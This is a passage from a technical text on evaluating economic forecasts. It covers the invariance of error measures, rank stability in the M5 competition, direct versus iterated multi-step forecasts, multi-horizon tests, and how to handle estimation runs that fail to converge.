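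The choice of measure makes no difference when one model has the lower MSPE for every weighted combination of the series, because that model also does better on the trace, every scaled sum, the geometric mean and the determinant. This condition can be checked by testing whether the difference between the two MSPE matrices is positive definite, a check that *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1996) attributes to Wallis. A and B fail it because B forecasts the third series better and A forecasts the other two better.

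### Can the same forecasts rank differently?

A forecaster can go further than changing a series' units and restate its level as the change from the previous quarter. A linear model of the level is equally a model of the change. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, argued that such a restatement can reverse MSPE rankings. One method can have the lowest MSPE for levels, another for changes, and yet another for combinations of the series.

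A small example shows how. Model C forecasts a single series one and two quarters ahead, with an MSPE of 4 at both horizons. Its two errors have a correlation of 0.9, so if it is too high for the first quarter it tends to be too high by a similar amount for the second. Model D has an MSPE of 2 at both horizons and uncorrelated errors. D is clearly better on levels. But the error in forecasting the change between the two quarters is the difference between the two level errors, so its mean square is

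$$4 + 4 - 2(0.9)(4) = 0.8 \text{ for C}, \qquad 2 + 2 = 4 \text{ for D}.$$

C is five times as accurate on the change. The errors in the level and the change are identical one quarter ahead, because the forecaster already knows the value at the origin, so the reversal can occur only at horizons of two quarters or more.

The ranking of models can also reverse with real data. In *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, an interview with Hendry, Ericsson (2016) recalls comparing two models of crude oil prices. The first model's MSPE was more than four times the second's for the price level, but less than half for the change in price. Hendry says that he and Clements found the problem by accident. An earlier simulation study by Engle and Yoo had reported that forecasts improved when the model imposed cointegration, a long-run relationship that keeps series from drifting apart. Clements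 and Hendry repeated the simulations and saw no improvement. The results differed because Engle and Yoo had computed MSPEs for the levels of the series, while Clements and Hendry had computed them for the stable combination of the series.

Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, sets out which measures stay the same under which restatements of the variables. If a forecaster replaces income and consumption with income and saving, the trace changes but the determinant doesn't. If the restatement mixes different quarters, as a switch from levels to changes does, the determinant at a single horizon can change as well. Clements and Hendry therefore proposed stacking the errors from every horizon up to $h$ into one vector and taking the determinant of its second-moment matrix. They called this matrix the generalised forecast-error second moment (GFESM). The determinant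 is $4 \times 4 - 3.6^2 = 3.04$ for model C and $2 \times 2 = 4$ for model D. Computing it from the changes gives the same values, so C does better either way.

The proposal was controversial. Twelve econometricians commented on the article in *On the Limitations of Comparing Mean Square Forecast Errors* (Baillie, Diebold and colleagues, 1993). Hendry recalls that many forecasters regarded MSPEs as central to their work, and that some discussants objected to the article's assumptions about the models it compared. Armstrong and Fildes (1995), in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objected that the article ignored criteria for a good measure other than invariance, and that its simulations had no obvious relation to real data. They also argued that earlier empirical work had shown the mean squared error to be a bad basis for comparing methods across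 series, which undermined the proposed measure because it had the same basis.

The example of C and D suggests a more basic objection to the GFESM, that its ranking does not depend on which restatement the user needs. Someone planning how much stock to hold needs the level and should choose D, whose errors are smaller at both horizons, but the GFESM ranks C first. Ignoring the user's needs makes the ranking the same for every restatement, but it seems a serious drawback. Hendry himself concedes that invariance "is not compelling" and that forecasters often report several measures.

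The determinant is also hard to estimate from few forecast origins. With three series and eight horizons, the stacked error vector has 24 entries, and its second-moment matrix has 300 distinct entries to estimate. With fewer than 24 origins, the estimated determinant is exactly zero for every model. The 73 origins in the earlier design avoid that, but they are still few for estimating 300 entries.

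Diebold, one of the twelve discussants, later showed with Christoffersen that the ordinary trace can miss the benefit of modelling related series jointly. In their example, one series is a random walk, meaning that each quarter adds a fresh shock to the previous value, and the other equals the first plus temporary noise. A joint model uses this link, which separate models ignore. If the shocks and noise have equal variance, then by their formulas the separate models' trace is 21 per cent higher than the joint model's at one quarter ahead, 4 per cent higher at eight and less than 1 per cent higher at fifty. The percentage difference shrinks because the accumulated shocks, which neither approach can foresee, come to dominate the sum. For the gap between the two series, however, the separate models' MSPE is 62 per cent higher at every horizon.

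Christoffersen and Diebold recommend choosing a measure that includes whatever the user values, in this case the gap. They treat the dependence on transformation as a reason to decide what the forecast is for, whereas Clements and Hendry treated it as a reason to find a measure without it. Christoffersen and Diebold seem to have the better argument, because a forecast of the level and a forecast of the change are different products, even if the same model supplies both.

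### How stable are the rankings?

The M5 competition of 2020 shows how weights and scaling can affect a ranking when there are many series. Entrants forecast 28 days of sales at ten American stores, for 30,490 combinations of product and store. The organisers also scored totals at eleven higher levels, up to total sales, making 42,840 series in all. For each series they took the square root of the MSPE scaled by the error of a naive forecast, then weighted the series by recent sales in dollars. Each of the twelve levels received a twelfth of the total weight, so the single series for total sales counted as much as the 30,490 product-store series combined.

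Hewamalage and colleagues tested whether such a ranking would hold on similar data. They split the bottom-level series into two halves, ranked the leading entries on each half, and computed the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if unrelated. They called the average over 76 splits rank stability, which the table gives for several measures. For the scaled and percentage measures without dollar weights, they first averaged within each level and then across levels.

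| Measure | Top 5 entries | Top 50 entries |
|---|---|---|
| M5's own measure (scaled, dollar-weighted) | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Same scaled error without dollar weights | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mean absolute error, dollar-weighted | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Absolute error as a share of test-period sales | 0.83 | 0.88 |

A stability of 0.29 is very low for halves of more than 15,000 series each. One cause was the dollar weights, which brought back the differences in scale that scaling had removed, and another was combining the levels. For the top 50 entries, the stability of M5's own measure was between 0.60 and 0.93 within any single level, compared with 0.56 for all levels together. Entries that did well on individual products tended not to do well on the totals. Scales taken from the sales history also gave less stable rankings than scales taken from the test period, though the authors caution that this may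 be peculiar to the M5 data.

Pooling all the series and averaging the scaled errors raised stability to at least 0.96. But total sales then counted as one series among 42,840, so the comparison is of little use to a retailer that plans by the total. In an experiment with only the top and bottom levels, giving total sales 5 per cent of the weight left the stability of the top-50 ranking close to its best value. Total sales still counted about 1,500 times as much as an average product series.

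Rankings were even less stable over time. The authors compared rankings from the first 14 days of the test period with those from the last 14. The correlation was −0.14 for M5's own measure, and none of the nine measures they tried gave a correlation above 0.10. This comparison is harder to interpret because the later days are also longer horizons, and some methods may be better at short horizons than at long ones, or the reverse. At the bottom level alone, the correlation for M5's measure was 0.74, so the instability came mostly from the totals. The authors still expect broad conclusions, such as the strength of methods based on decision trees, to hold.

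A stable measure isn't necessarily a good one, since, as the authors note, ranking the methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. The symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the sum of forecast and outcome, was among the most stable measures. But when the authors multiplied each method's bottom-level forecasts by the constant that minimised this error, that constant was zero for every method. Many products sell nothing on many days, so forecasting zero sales gets the best score.

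With only three series, a forecaster can leave out one at a time and compare the sums again. Without the third series, the error sums are 5 for A and 6 for B, so A wins. B still wins when either of the other two is left out, so its win on the full sum depends on the third series.

### One number or a table

When errors have a known cost, the choice of error measure need not be a matter of personal taste, a possibility Ahlburg (1992) raised in *A Commentary on Error Measures*. If a squared unit of error on series $i$ costs $w_i$, the weighted trace is the expected cost, and the model with the lower one is the right choice. The weights convert errors in different units and scales into money. If the cost rises in proportion to the error rather than its square, a cost-weighted absolute error is the better measure. In the M5 data, the dollar-weighted absolute error also gives a more stable ranking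 than the competition's own measure.

A forecaster who knows the costs only roughly may still be able to choose between A and B. B is better than A only if $10w_3$ exceeds $0.2w_1 + 0.8w_2$. If errors on the first two series are equally costly, B is better when a squared unit of error on the third costs more than a tenth as much as on either of the others.

Hendry observes that macroeconomics rarely has a well-defined link between forecast errors and their costs. Published forecasts also have many different users, and *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that this makes it impractical to use the same measure to estimate and evaluate a model. An unsuitable measure can still do harm, though. According to Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, businesses often evaluate their forecasting with measures that distort its link to economic performance.

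In that situation a table of relative MSPEs by series is better than any single number. For B against A the entries are 1.20, 1.20 and 0.90, so a reader who needs only the third series can see that B is the better model for it. Given only the overall figure of 1.09, that reader would wrongly choose A. Forecasting competitions have the same problem. Makridakis and colleagues say they typically choose winners by average performance over the whole data set, so the winner may not be the best method for each kind of data in it.

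A table of forty series is long, so it helps to group them, for example into prices, output and interest rates, and report a geometric mean for each group. If the forecaster must also choose one model overall, the geometric mean over all the series is a reasonable default when no series matters more than the others and none has an MSPE close to zero. The forecaster should decide how to combine the errors before seeing them, for the same reason as with the choice of split.

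## What changes as the forecast horizon grows?

A model that forecasts best one quarter ahead may not be best two years ahead. Errors usually grow with the horizon, and the forecasts of different models usually become more alike.

### How errors grow

Suppose a series has mean zero and follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and shocks of variance 1. The best forecast $h$ periods ahead is $0.8^h$ times the current value. Its error consists of the shocks that arrive after the origin, with the older ones partly faded:

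$$e_{t+h} = u_{t+h} + 0.8\,u_{t+h-1} + \dots + 0.8^{h-1}u_{t+1}, \qquad \text{MSPE}(h) = \frac{1-0.64^h}{0.36}.$$

As $h$ grows, the MSPE rises towards 1/0.36, or 2.78, which is the variance of the series and so also the MSPE of always forecasting the mean. The last column of the table shows how much less accurate the forecasts are with a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

| Horizon | MSPE, correct model | Gain over forecasting the mean | Extra MSPE with coefficient 0.6 |
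|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 64% | 11% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 41% | 13% |
| 4 | 2.31 | 17% | 9% |
| 8 | 2.70 | 3% | 2% |
| 12 | 2.76 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

By period 12 both models' forecasts are very close to the mean, so a mistake that raises forecast error by 13 per cent at two periods raises it by only 0.4 per cent. No realistic number of forecast origins would be enough to detect a difference that small. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) gives a real example, comparing an AR(1) with a rolling average and with a constant forecast of 2 per cent. The average loss differential shrank as the horizon lengthened.

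In a VAR(1) with coefficient matrix $A$, the MSPE matrix is $\sum_{j=0}^{h-1} A^j\,\Sigma_u\,(A^j)'$. If the series are stationary, it levels off at their covariance matrix, and this takes longer when they are more persistent. With a coefficient of 0.98 instead of 0.8, the MSPE at 12 periods is still 62 per cent lower than that of forecasting the mean. The MSPE of a random walk is $h$ times the shock variance, so it grows without limit. Long horizons can therefore still help distinguish between models of interest rates or price levels, especially models that disagree about whether the series returns to a mean.

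The MSPE of the best possible forecast cannot fall as the horizon grows. Patton and Timmermann showed this, and *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) restates and extends their result. If a two-year-ahead forecast were more accurate than a one-year-ahead forecast of the same quarter, the forecaster could keep the older one. A measured MSPE that falls with the horizon by more than chance would explain is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the short-horizon forecasts.

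### One model run forward, or one model per horizon

An iterated forecast comes from a single one-period model. The forecaster predicts quarter $t+1$, treats that prediction as data to predict quarter $t+2$, and continues to quarter $t+h$. A direct forecast comes from a separate regression of the outcome $h$ quarters ahead on the values known at the origin:

$$y_{t+h} = b_h + B_{h,1}\,y_t + \dots + B_{h,p}\,y_{t+1-p} + e_{t+h}.$$

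Iterated and direct forecasts are identical at one quarter ahead. For horizons up to eight quarters, an iterated VAR(4) for three series has 39 coefficients, while the direct version has 39 for each horizon, or 312. The direct regression also has fewer usable rows as the horizon grows. At origin 120, its last usable row for $h=8$ pairs the values of quarter 112 with the outcome in quarter 120, because any later row would use data from after the origin.

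The choice between iterated and direct forecasts involves a tradeoff between bias and variance. As an example of the bias, suppose a series depends on its last two values, with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, but the forecaster uses only one lag. With unlimited data, the one-period regression gives a coefficient of 0.71. Iterating it to two periods gives 0.51, while the direct regression gives 0.66, the best single coefficient at that horizon. The iterated MSPE is 3.8 per cent higher than the direct MSPE at two periods and 5.6 per cent higher at four. Adding the missing lag removes the difference.

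To see the effect of estimation variance, suppose instead that the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 is correct and the forecaster has 200 observations. By large-sample theory, estimating the coefficient adds about 0.5 per cent to the iterated MSPE at eight periods and about 2 per cent to the direct one. The direct figure is larger because the direct regression is estimated from eight-period outcomes that largely repeat one another, while the iterated model uses every one-period step.

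According to Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, theorists have tended to favour direct forecasts, because a short autoregression is unlikely to be exactly right. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, qualify the usual account. They prove that any direct two-period forecast from a linear model with two lags can also come from iterating some one-period model with two lags. The iterated method's bias is therefore not a lack of flexibility in that case. It arises because least squares picks the coefficients that fit best one period ahead. (With a single lag the result fails, since the iterated coefficient is a square and cannot be negative.)

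Iterating a nonlinear model can make it more flexible. Green and colleagues trained very small neural networks, with 50 lags and two hidden units, to forecast a standard benchmark series two steps ahead. Over 50 random starts, the iterated networks had lower average test error than the direct ones, but their results varied more.

Many neural networks use neither method and output all horizons at once, including all nine architectures in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026). Comparing such a network with an iterated VAR therefore compares their multi-step forecasting strategies as well as the models themselves. *Stratify* (2024), which surveys these strategies, concludes that it is not obvious which one to use in practice.

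### The evidence from 170 American series

Marcellino and colleagues compared direct and iterated forecasts on 170 monthly American macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2002. Their forecasts start in January 1979 for most series and look 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, with models estimated on an expanding sample. They used four lags, twelve lags, or a number between zero and twelve chosen by AIC or BIC at each forecast origin. AIC is an information criterion like BIC, but it usually penalizes extra lags less, so it tends to choose more of them. They also drew 2,000 pairs of series from different categories and forecast each pair with a VAR. The table gives the direct method's MSPE divided by the iterated method's, averaged over the series.

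| Model and lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One series, 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| One series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| One series, BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| One series, AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Two-series VAR, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Two-series VAR, 12 lags | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Two-series VAR, BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
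| Two-series VAR, AIC | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

Direct forecasts do slightly better than iterated ones at short horizons when the models have few lags, but worse at 24 months regardless of the number of lags. The disadvantage is larger in the VARs, which have more coefficients to estimate. These results are arithmetic means of the ratio of direct to iterated forecast error. Such means can mislead, but the medians for single series at 24 months are also above 1, between 1.04 and 1.09. Direct forecasts did slightly better relative to iterated ones in the later half of the evaluation period than in the earlier half. We would expect this if estimation error were their main problem, because the later forecasts were based on more data.

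The 35 series on prices, wages and money were an exception. With BIC lags, the MSPE of direct forecasts averaged 14 per cent below that of iterated forecasts at both 6 and 12 months. With twelve lags in both models, this advantage disappeared, which suggests that BIC, applied to one-month-ahead errors, had left out lags that the iterated models needed for forecasts a year ahead. Other criteria are built for the $h$-step error. Across all 170 series, iterated forecasts with AIC lags had the lowest average MSPE, or tied for it, at every horizon.

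Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, extended the experiment to models that use information from all 170 series. A VAR in 170 series would have far too many coefficients, so they extracted one common factor from each of five categories, such as employment or interest rates. They then used a factor-augmented VAR, which forecasts each series from its own past and these five factors. They used rolling windows of 120 or 240 months, so estimation error did not shrink as the sample moved forward.

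With a 120-month estimation window and AIC selection, the iterated factor models had an average MSPE of 0.98 at 3 months ahead and 1.07 at 24, relative to an iterated one-series model with the same window. The direct factor models had 0.99 and 1.25. Doubling the window to 240 months removed nearly all of the direct models' disadvantage. They were slightly better than the iterated models up to a year ahead and slightly worse at two years, 1.13 against 1.12.

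Results differed by type of series, which these averages don't show. At 6 months, with the shorter window, the iterated factor models beat the one-series benchmark on 54 per cent of the series, but their average MSPE was 3 per cent higher. They did badly on prices, wages and money. For those series, with 240 months of data, the iterated factor models' squared bias at 24 months was 1.24 times the benchmark's entire MSPE, compared with 0.25 times for the direct models.

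The same paper also simulates data designed to suit direct forecasts. In that design, one factor affected the target only through a chain of two others, so it was useful mainly at longer horizons, and a model chosen for its one-period forecasts might leave it out. The direct method was still more accurate in only a few cases. On this evidence, iterated forecasts with many lags are a reasonable default for linear models estimated on a few decades of data. Direct forecasts are worth adding as separate candidates when the one-period model seems to miss long lags, as with prices.

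### Why errors overlap

Forecasts made at nearby dates are affected by some of the same shocks, so even a correct model's $h$-period errors are correlated when the forecasts are made up to $h-1$ periods apart. In the AR(1) example, the errors of forecasts made one quarter apart have a correlation of 0.71 at the four-quarter horizon and 0.79 at the eight-quarter horizon.

Overlap between forecast periods reduces the amount of evidence in a long-horizon average. If the series follows the AR(1) with normal shocks, the rolling-origin design's 77 four-quarter errors estimate the MSPE about as precisely as 31 independent errors would, and its 73 eight-quarter errors about as precisely as 19. A standard error that ignores the overlap will therefore usually be too small.

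Errors at different horizons overlap as well. The eight-quarter forecast made in quarter $t$ and the seven-quarter forecast made in quarter $t+1$ predict the same outcome, and in the example their errors have a correlation of 0.99. If a recession surprises every model, its quarters enter the averages at all eight horizons. Winning at horizons five through eight is therefore closer to winning one comparison than four. Quaedvlieg (2018) similarly notes in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* that adding a second horizon provides less information than doubling the evaluation period.

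### Judging several horizons together

The most informative presentation is a table of relative MSPEs by series and horizon. For three series and eight horizons, it has 24 entries per model, which is still readable, but the entries can seem to contradict one another. Quaedvlieg compares direct and iterated forecasts of production workers' earnings at every horizon from 2 to 24 months. The direct forecasts did better at most horizons, but the difference was statistically significant at only six, and the iterated forecasts did better at six others. Most of these reversals are probably noise, even though it would be easy to invent an explanation for each.

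A forecaster who needs one answer can average over horizons, with weights fixed before seeing the errors. A plain average of MSPEs gives more weight to longer horizons, because MSPEs grow with the horizon. In the AR(1) example, horizons five to eight supply 60 per cent of the sum over eight horizons, and horizon one supplies 6 per cent. Averaging the logs of the relative MSPEs gives each horizon equal influence. Better still, the weights can reflect how the forecasts will be used. A retailer whose orders take two quarters to arrive has little reason to care about quarter seven. Someone who needs total growth over the next year should score the forecast of the total, because the errors in the four quarters may partly cancel.

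Quaedvlieg turns these ideas into two formal tests. Let $\mu_h$ be the expected loss differential at horizon $h$, the old model's loss minus the new model's, so that a positive value favours the new model. The new model has uniform superiority if it is better at every horizon, and average superiority if it is better on a weighted average:

$$\min_h \mu_h > 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_h w_h\,\mu_h > 0.$$

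The average test divides the weighted average of the observed differentials by its standard error. The uniform test divides the average differential at each horizon by its standard error and keeps the smallest result. Quaedvlieg finds the critical values by bootstrap, recomputing the statistic on many artificial samples. Each sample consists of blocks averaging 20 consecutive periods, drawn from the observed differentials with all the horizons kept together. This preserves the dependence over time and across horizons.

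For a single horizon, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires a statistic above 1.645. With many horizons, the critical value for the uniform test is lower and can be negative, because even a model that is truly better at every horizon will probably do worse at some of them by chance.

That leniency can produce false positives. In one set of simulations, the new model was worse at the first horizon and better at the other 19, so it was not uniformly superior. When it was only slightly worse at the first horizon, the uniform test still indicated uniform superiority in up to about 20 per cent of samples, against a nominal 5 per cent. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023) have since proposed a revised test in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*.

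Adding horizons does not always make the tests more powerful. When the average gap between the models stayed constant but its variance grew with the horizon, a test using 20 horizons detected the better model less than half as often as a test using one horizon.

Quaedvlieg reran the comparison of direct and iterated forecasts on the 170 series, at every horizon from 2 to 24 months. With twelve lags, tests run separately at each horizon favoured the iterated method for more than 40 per cent of the series at 11 months but fewer than 30 per cent at 13. The average test was steadier, favouring it for between 40 and 60 per cent. The uniform test favoured it for about 20 per cent once all the horizons were included. Direct forecasts won no more often than expected by chance, except over short horizons with lags chosen by BIC.

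The rerun used a rolling window of 120 months because the theory behind the tests does not allow expanding estimation. A window that short probably favours the iterated method, which is less affected by estimation error. A forecaster applying these tests to the 200-quarter case would also have to switch to a fixed or rolling scheme.

The average test also requires a loss at every horizon for every date. When *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) averaged over eight horizons, it had to drop each year in which any horizon was missing, which left 33 years. If one model is best at short horizons and another at long ones, the comparison shouldn't aim to pick one winner. *Horizon confidence sets* (Fosten and Gutknecht, 2020) proposes a procedure that can drop a model at some horizons and keep it at others.

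### A case where the winner depends on horizon and period

Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, compare forecasts of American output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1992 to 2007. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives the economy's movements from assumptions about how households, firms and the central bank behave. They compared the well-known Smets and Wouters (2007) DSGE model with an autoregression, a three-variable VAR, a seven-variable Bayesian VAR and a random walk, which forecasts no change. They used real-time data and 20-year rolling windows, and made direct forecasts from the autoregressions and the VAR.

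The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by the DSGE model's, so a number below 1 means the simpler model did better.

| Variable and model | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, autoregression | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Output growth, three-variable VAR | 1.09 | 1.46 | 1.59 |
| Output growth, random walk | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Inflation, autoregression | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
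| Inflation, three-variable VAR | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Inflation, random walk | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

For output growth, the autoregression did best one quarter ahead and the DSGE model did better at nearly all longer horizons, though none of the differences between the two was statistically significant. For inflation the order was reversed, and the autoregression's advantage was significant at most horizons from three quarters on.

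The choice of benchmark also matters. Earlier studies usually compared DSGE models with the large Bayesian VAR. Its root mean squared error for inflation one quarter ahead was 2.66 times the DSGE model's, so the DSGE model seems excellent against that benchmark alone. The authors conclude that smaller models are better benchmarks, and their inflation results clearly support this. But for output growth six or more quarters ahead, the Bayesian VAR did better than the three-variable VAR.

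The ranking for inflation also depends on the estimation scheme. With expanding instead of rolling windows, the DSGE model had the lower error at every horizon. The autoregression's error was 1.12 times as large at one quarter and 1.55 times as large at eight. The paper describes the two sets of results as qualitatively similar, which is fair for output growth but not for inflation. Most of the change came from the autoregression, whose root error at eight quarters was about 0.27 percentage points with rolling windows and 0.40 with expanding ones, while the DSGE model's fell from 0.31 to 0.26. The autoregression probably did worse because the expanding sample never drops the high inflation of the 1970s.

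The DSGE model's output forecast errors also fall as the horizon grows, which should not happen. With expanding windows, its root error was 0.54 one quarter ahead and 0.44 eight quarters ahead. The evaluation periods at the two horizons differ slightly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model's short-run predictions were adding noise. The study's tests also indicate that most of its forecasts could have been improved with information available at the time.

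The rankings also changed over the years, as is common in economic data (Rossi, 2021, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*). Gürkaynak and colleagues repeated their tests on successive spans of about seven years. The autoregression's short-horizon advantage on output growth was clear in the 1990s but had disappeared by the mid-2000s. On inflation, the DSGE model became less accurate relative to the simpler models at most horizons. The researchers suggest this may be because its designers built it to fit data up to about 2004, so only the last few years were a true test.

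The evidence for such shifts is thin at long horizons. The full evaluation covers about 56 quarters, or seven non-overlapping eight-quarter stretches, and a seven-year span contains between three and four. Testing each horizon and span separately also raises the chance of a false finding. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) proposes a test that searches all horizons and periods at once for episodes in which a new model did better, using a higher critical value to account for the search.

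## What should be done when a model fails to converge?

The rolling-origin procedure requires estimating every model at every origin, and some of these estimations fail. Failure is rare for a VAR fitted by least squares, because a formula gives its coefficients directly as long as there are enough observations. Many richer models have no such formula, so software has to search for the coefficients that maximise the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the model. If the search ends without a usable answer, the model has no valid forecast for that origin, and how the forecaster handles the gap can determine which model ranks first.

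### Why estimation fails

A vector autoregressive moving-average (VARMA) model adds past shocks to the past values in a VAR. There are good reasons to use one. If a VAR describes a group of series but the forecaster observes only some of them, the observed ones follow a VARMA, according to *Scalable estimation of VARMA models* (2026). The difficulty is that different coefficients can describe the same data. The simplest case has one series:

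$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + u_t - \phi\, u_{t-1}.$$

If the series is pure noise, so that $y_t = u_t$ in every period, this equation holds for any value of $\phi$. The likelihood is then the same for every value, so the search has no peak to find. Restrictions on the coefficients prevent different values from giving exactly the same likelihood, but some can still give nearly the same one. If the coefficient on the past value is 0.50 and the one on the past shock is −0.45, the two almost cancel, and 200 quarters of data may not be enough to locate the peak. The review *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models* (2024) discusses how to estimate models with restricted coefficients.

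VARMA estimation is also slow, because each step of the search runs through the entire history. In a typical implementation, the time per step rises with the cube of the number of series, so doubling the number of series makes each step take about eight times as long. A forecaster who has to repeat the search at 80 origins will probably set a time limit, and any run that reaches it counts as a failure.

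State-space models, which describe the observed series through unobserved components such as a trend, often have several local optima, where the likelihood is higher than anywhere nearby but lower than at the true peak. *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2017) describes a related problem with VARs for series recorded less often than the model's time step. Many different coefficient values fit such data fairly well, so the paper's estimation algorithm starts from several random points to avoid poor local optima. It also converges slowly because so many values are missing.

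An error-correction model describes series that return to a long-run relationship after a shock, as income and consumption might. Its basic version, like the VAR, can be estimated with a formula, so the estimates almost always exist, but they can still be useless. If the estimated speed of return is close to zero, the data contain almost no information about the relationship. If it has the wrong sign, the model has an explosive root, and its forecasts move away from the relationship at a growing rate. After eight quarters, a gap that widens by 5 per cent a quarter is about 1.5 times its original size, and one that widens by 30 per cent is about eight times.

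Multivariate volatility models let the covariance matrix of the shocks change over time, which can require thousands of parameters. The matrix for $k$ series has $N = k(k+1)/2$ distinct entries. In the most general version of the standard model, each entry depends on a constant, $N$ products of the latest shocks and the $N$ previous entries. The model therefore has $N + 2N^2$ parameters, or 78 for three series and 6,105 for ten. The matrix must also be a valid covariance matrix in every period, or the likelihood is undefined. Forecasters therefore use restricted versions, but even these can fail to converge when volatility barely changes, because the data then contain little information about how it evolves.

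### Failures without an error message

Software signals some failures with an error, a warning or missing values. Other failed runs end normally but return bad estimates. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, found both kinds when they compared forecasting methods on simulated series from nine known processes. In one experiment, they fitted ARIMA, a single-series model built from past values and past shocks, to 200 seasonal series of 24 months each, using the correct number of lags. The estimation failed to converge for 156 of them. They kept the estimates the software returned but chose not to interpret the result.

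The other failure was harder to spot. On 96-month series from the same process, the exponential smoothing method in StatsForecast, a Python library, had an average scaled error of 2.41, compared with 1.04 for the same method in an R package. The Python search had settled on a value near zero for the parameter that lets the seasonal pattern evolve, while the R search found a high one. The researchers found the problem by refitting the series with the R package, which few forecasters would do for a method that appeared to be working.

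An undetected convergence failure can dominate the MSPE. If a model's squared errors average 1 and one of its 80 forecasts misses by 30 times the typical amount, that forecast alone adds 900/80, or about 11, to the MSPE. The model will rank last even if it was the most accurate at the other 79 origins.

Most of these failures can be caught with a few automatic checks at each origin:

- Is the likelihood flat in every direction at the reported peak, and does it fall away on all sides?
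- Is the largest root of the system no greater than one?
- Is the estimated covariance matrix valid?
- Is the forecast within a plausible range, for instance no further from the last value than five times the largest change ever recorded over that horizon?

A forecaster can treat a forecast that fails a check as a convergence failure. The checks must apply to every model and use only data up to the forecast origin, so they cannot depend on the forecast's error. In 2008, a forecaster could have rejected a prediction of 40 per cent growth as absurd, but could not have known to reject a reasonable forecast that the recession later proved wrong. Removing large errors afterwards would make every model look better, especially the least stable ones.

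A good forecast can get a bad score when a scaled error has a denominator close to zero. For one series in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), the denominator was $10^{-9}$, so two neural networks that forecast small positive values instead of exactly zero had scores of $4\times10^8$ and $6\times10^7$. The remedy is to change the scale or leave the series out for all the models, because the scaled error on that series is not meaningful for any of them.

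### Ten missing forecasts

Suppose models A and B forecast one quarter ahead from 100 origins, of which 90 are calm and 10 are turbulent. In the calm origins, A's MSPE is 1.1 and B's is 1.0. In the turbulent ones, B's is 9 and A fails to converge. B's overall MSPE is (90 × 1.0 + 10 × 9)/100 = 1.8. A's depends on how the forecaster handles the ten missing forecasts. For the last three rows of the table, suppose that in the turbulent origins a simple fallback model has an MSPE of 12 and A's would be 8 if it used its last valid estimates, and that the penalty is twice B's MSPE.

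| Treatment of A's ten failures | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ten forecasts for A only | 1.10 | 1.80 | A |
| Drop the ten origins for both models | 1.10 | 1.00 | B |
| Use the simple model's forecasts | 2.19 | 1.80 | B |
| Reuse A's last valid estimates | 1.79 | 1.80 | A, barely |
| Assign a penalty of 18 | 2.79 | 1.80 | B |

A wins if the forecasts used to replace its missing ones have an average squared error below 8.1, and loses if their error is above that. Because A produced no forecasts at those origins, choosing a winner requires deciding what A's user would have done when it failed to converge.

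### Leaving out the failures

Dropping only A's missing forecasts makes A look better than it is by leaving out the hardest quarters. This gives the same average error as assuming that A would have done as well in turbulent quarters as it did in calm ones. The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. A volatility model that fails in calm periods, when there is little volatility to model, would be scored mostly on turbulent ones.

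Dropping only the failed results still seems to be the most common treatment. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, reviewed 482 studies that test statistical methods on artificial data. Only 23 per cent mentioned failures or other missing results, 19 per cent gave their frequency, and 14 per cent said how they had handled them or that there had been none. Among the 81 studies whose treatment the reviewers could identify, 43 per cent had dropped only the failed results, and 80 per cent gave no clear reason for their choice. The studies come from statistics and psychology journals, so practice in forecast comparisons may differ. Some of the studies that did not mention failures may have used methods that never fail.

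How a study handles runs that fail to converge can affect practice for decades. Medical researchers have long followed a rule that a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, needs at least ten cases of the outcome per predictor. The simulation study behind the rule has been cited more than 8,000 times. Later research found that its results were driven by how it treated runs that had not converged.

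Dropping the ten origins for both models is fairer, because A and B are then scored on the same quarters. But the comparison measures only how accurate they are when A converges. Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, call this conditional performance and ask why one method's score should depend on when another method fails.

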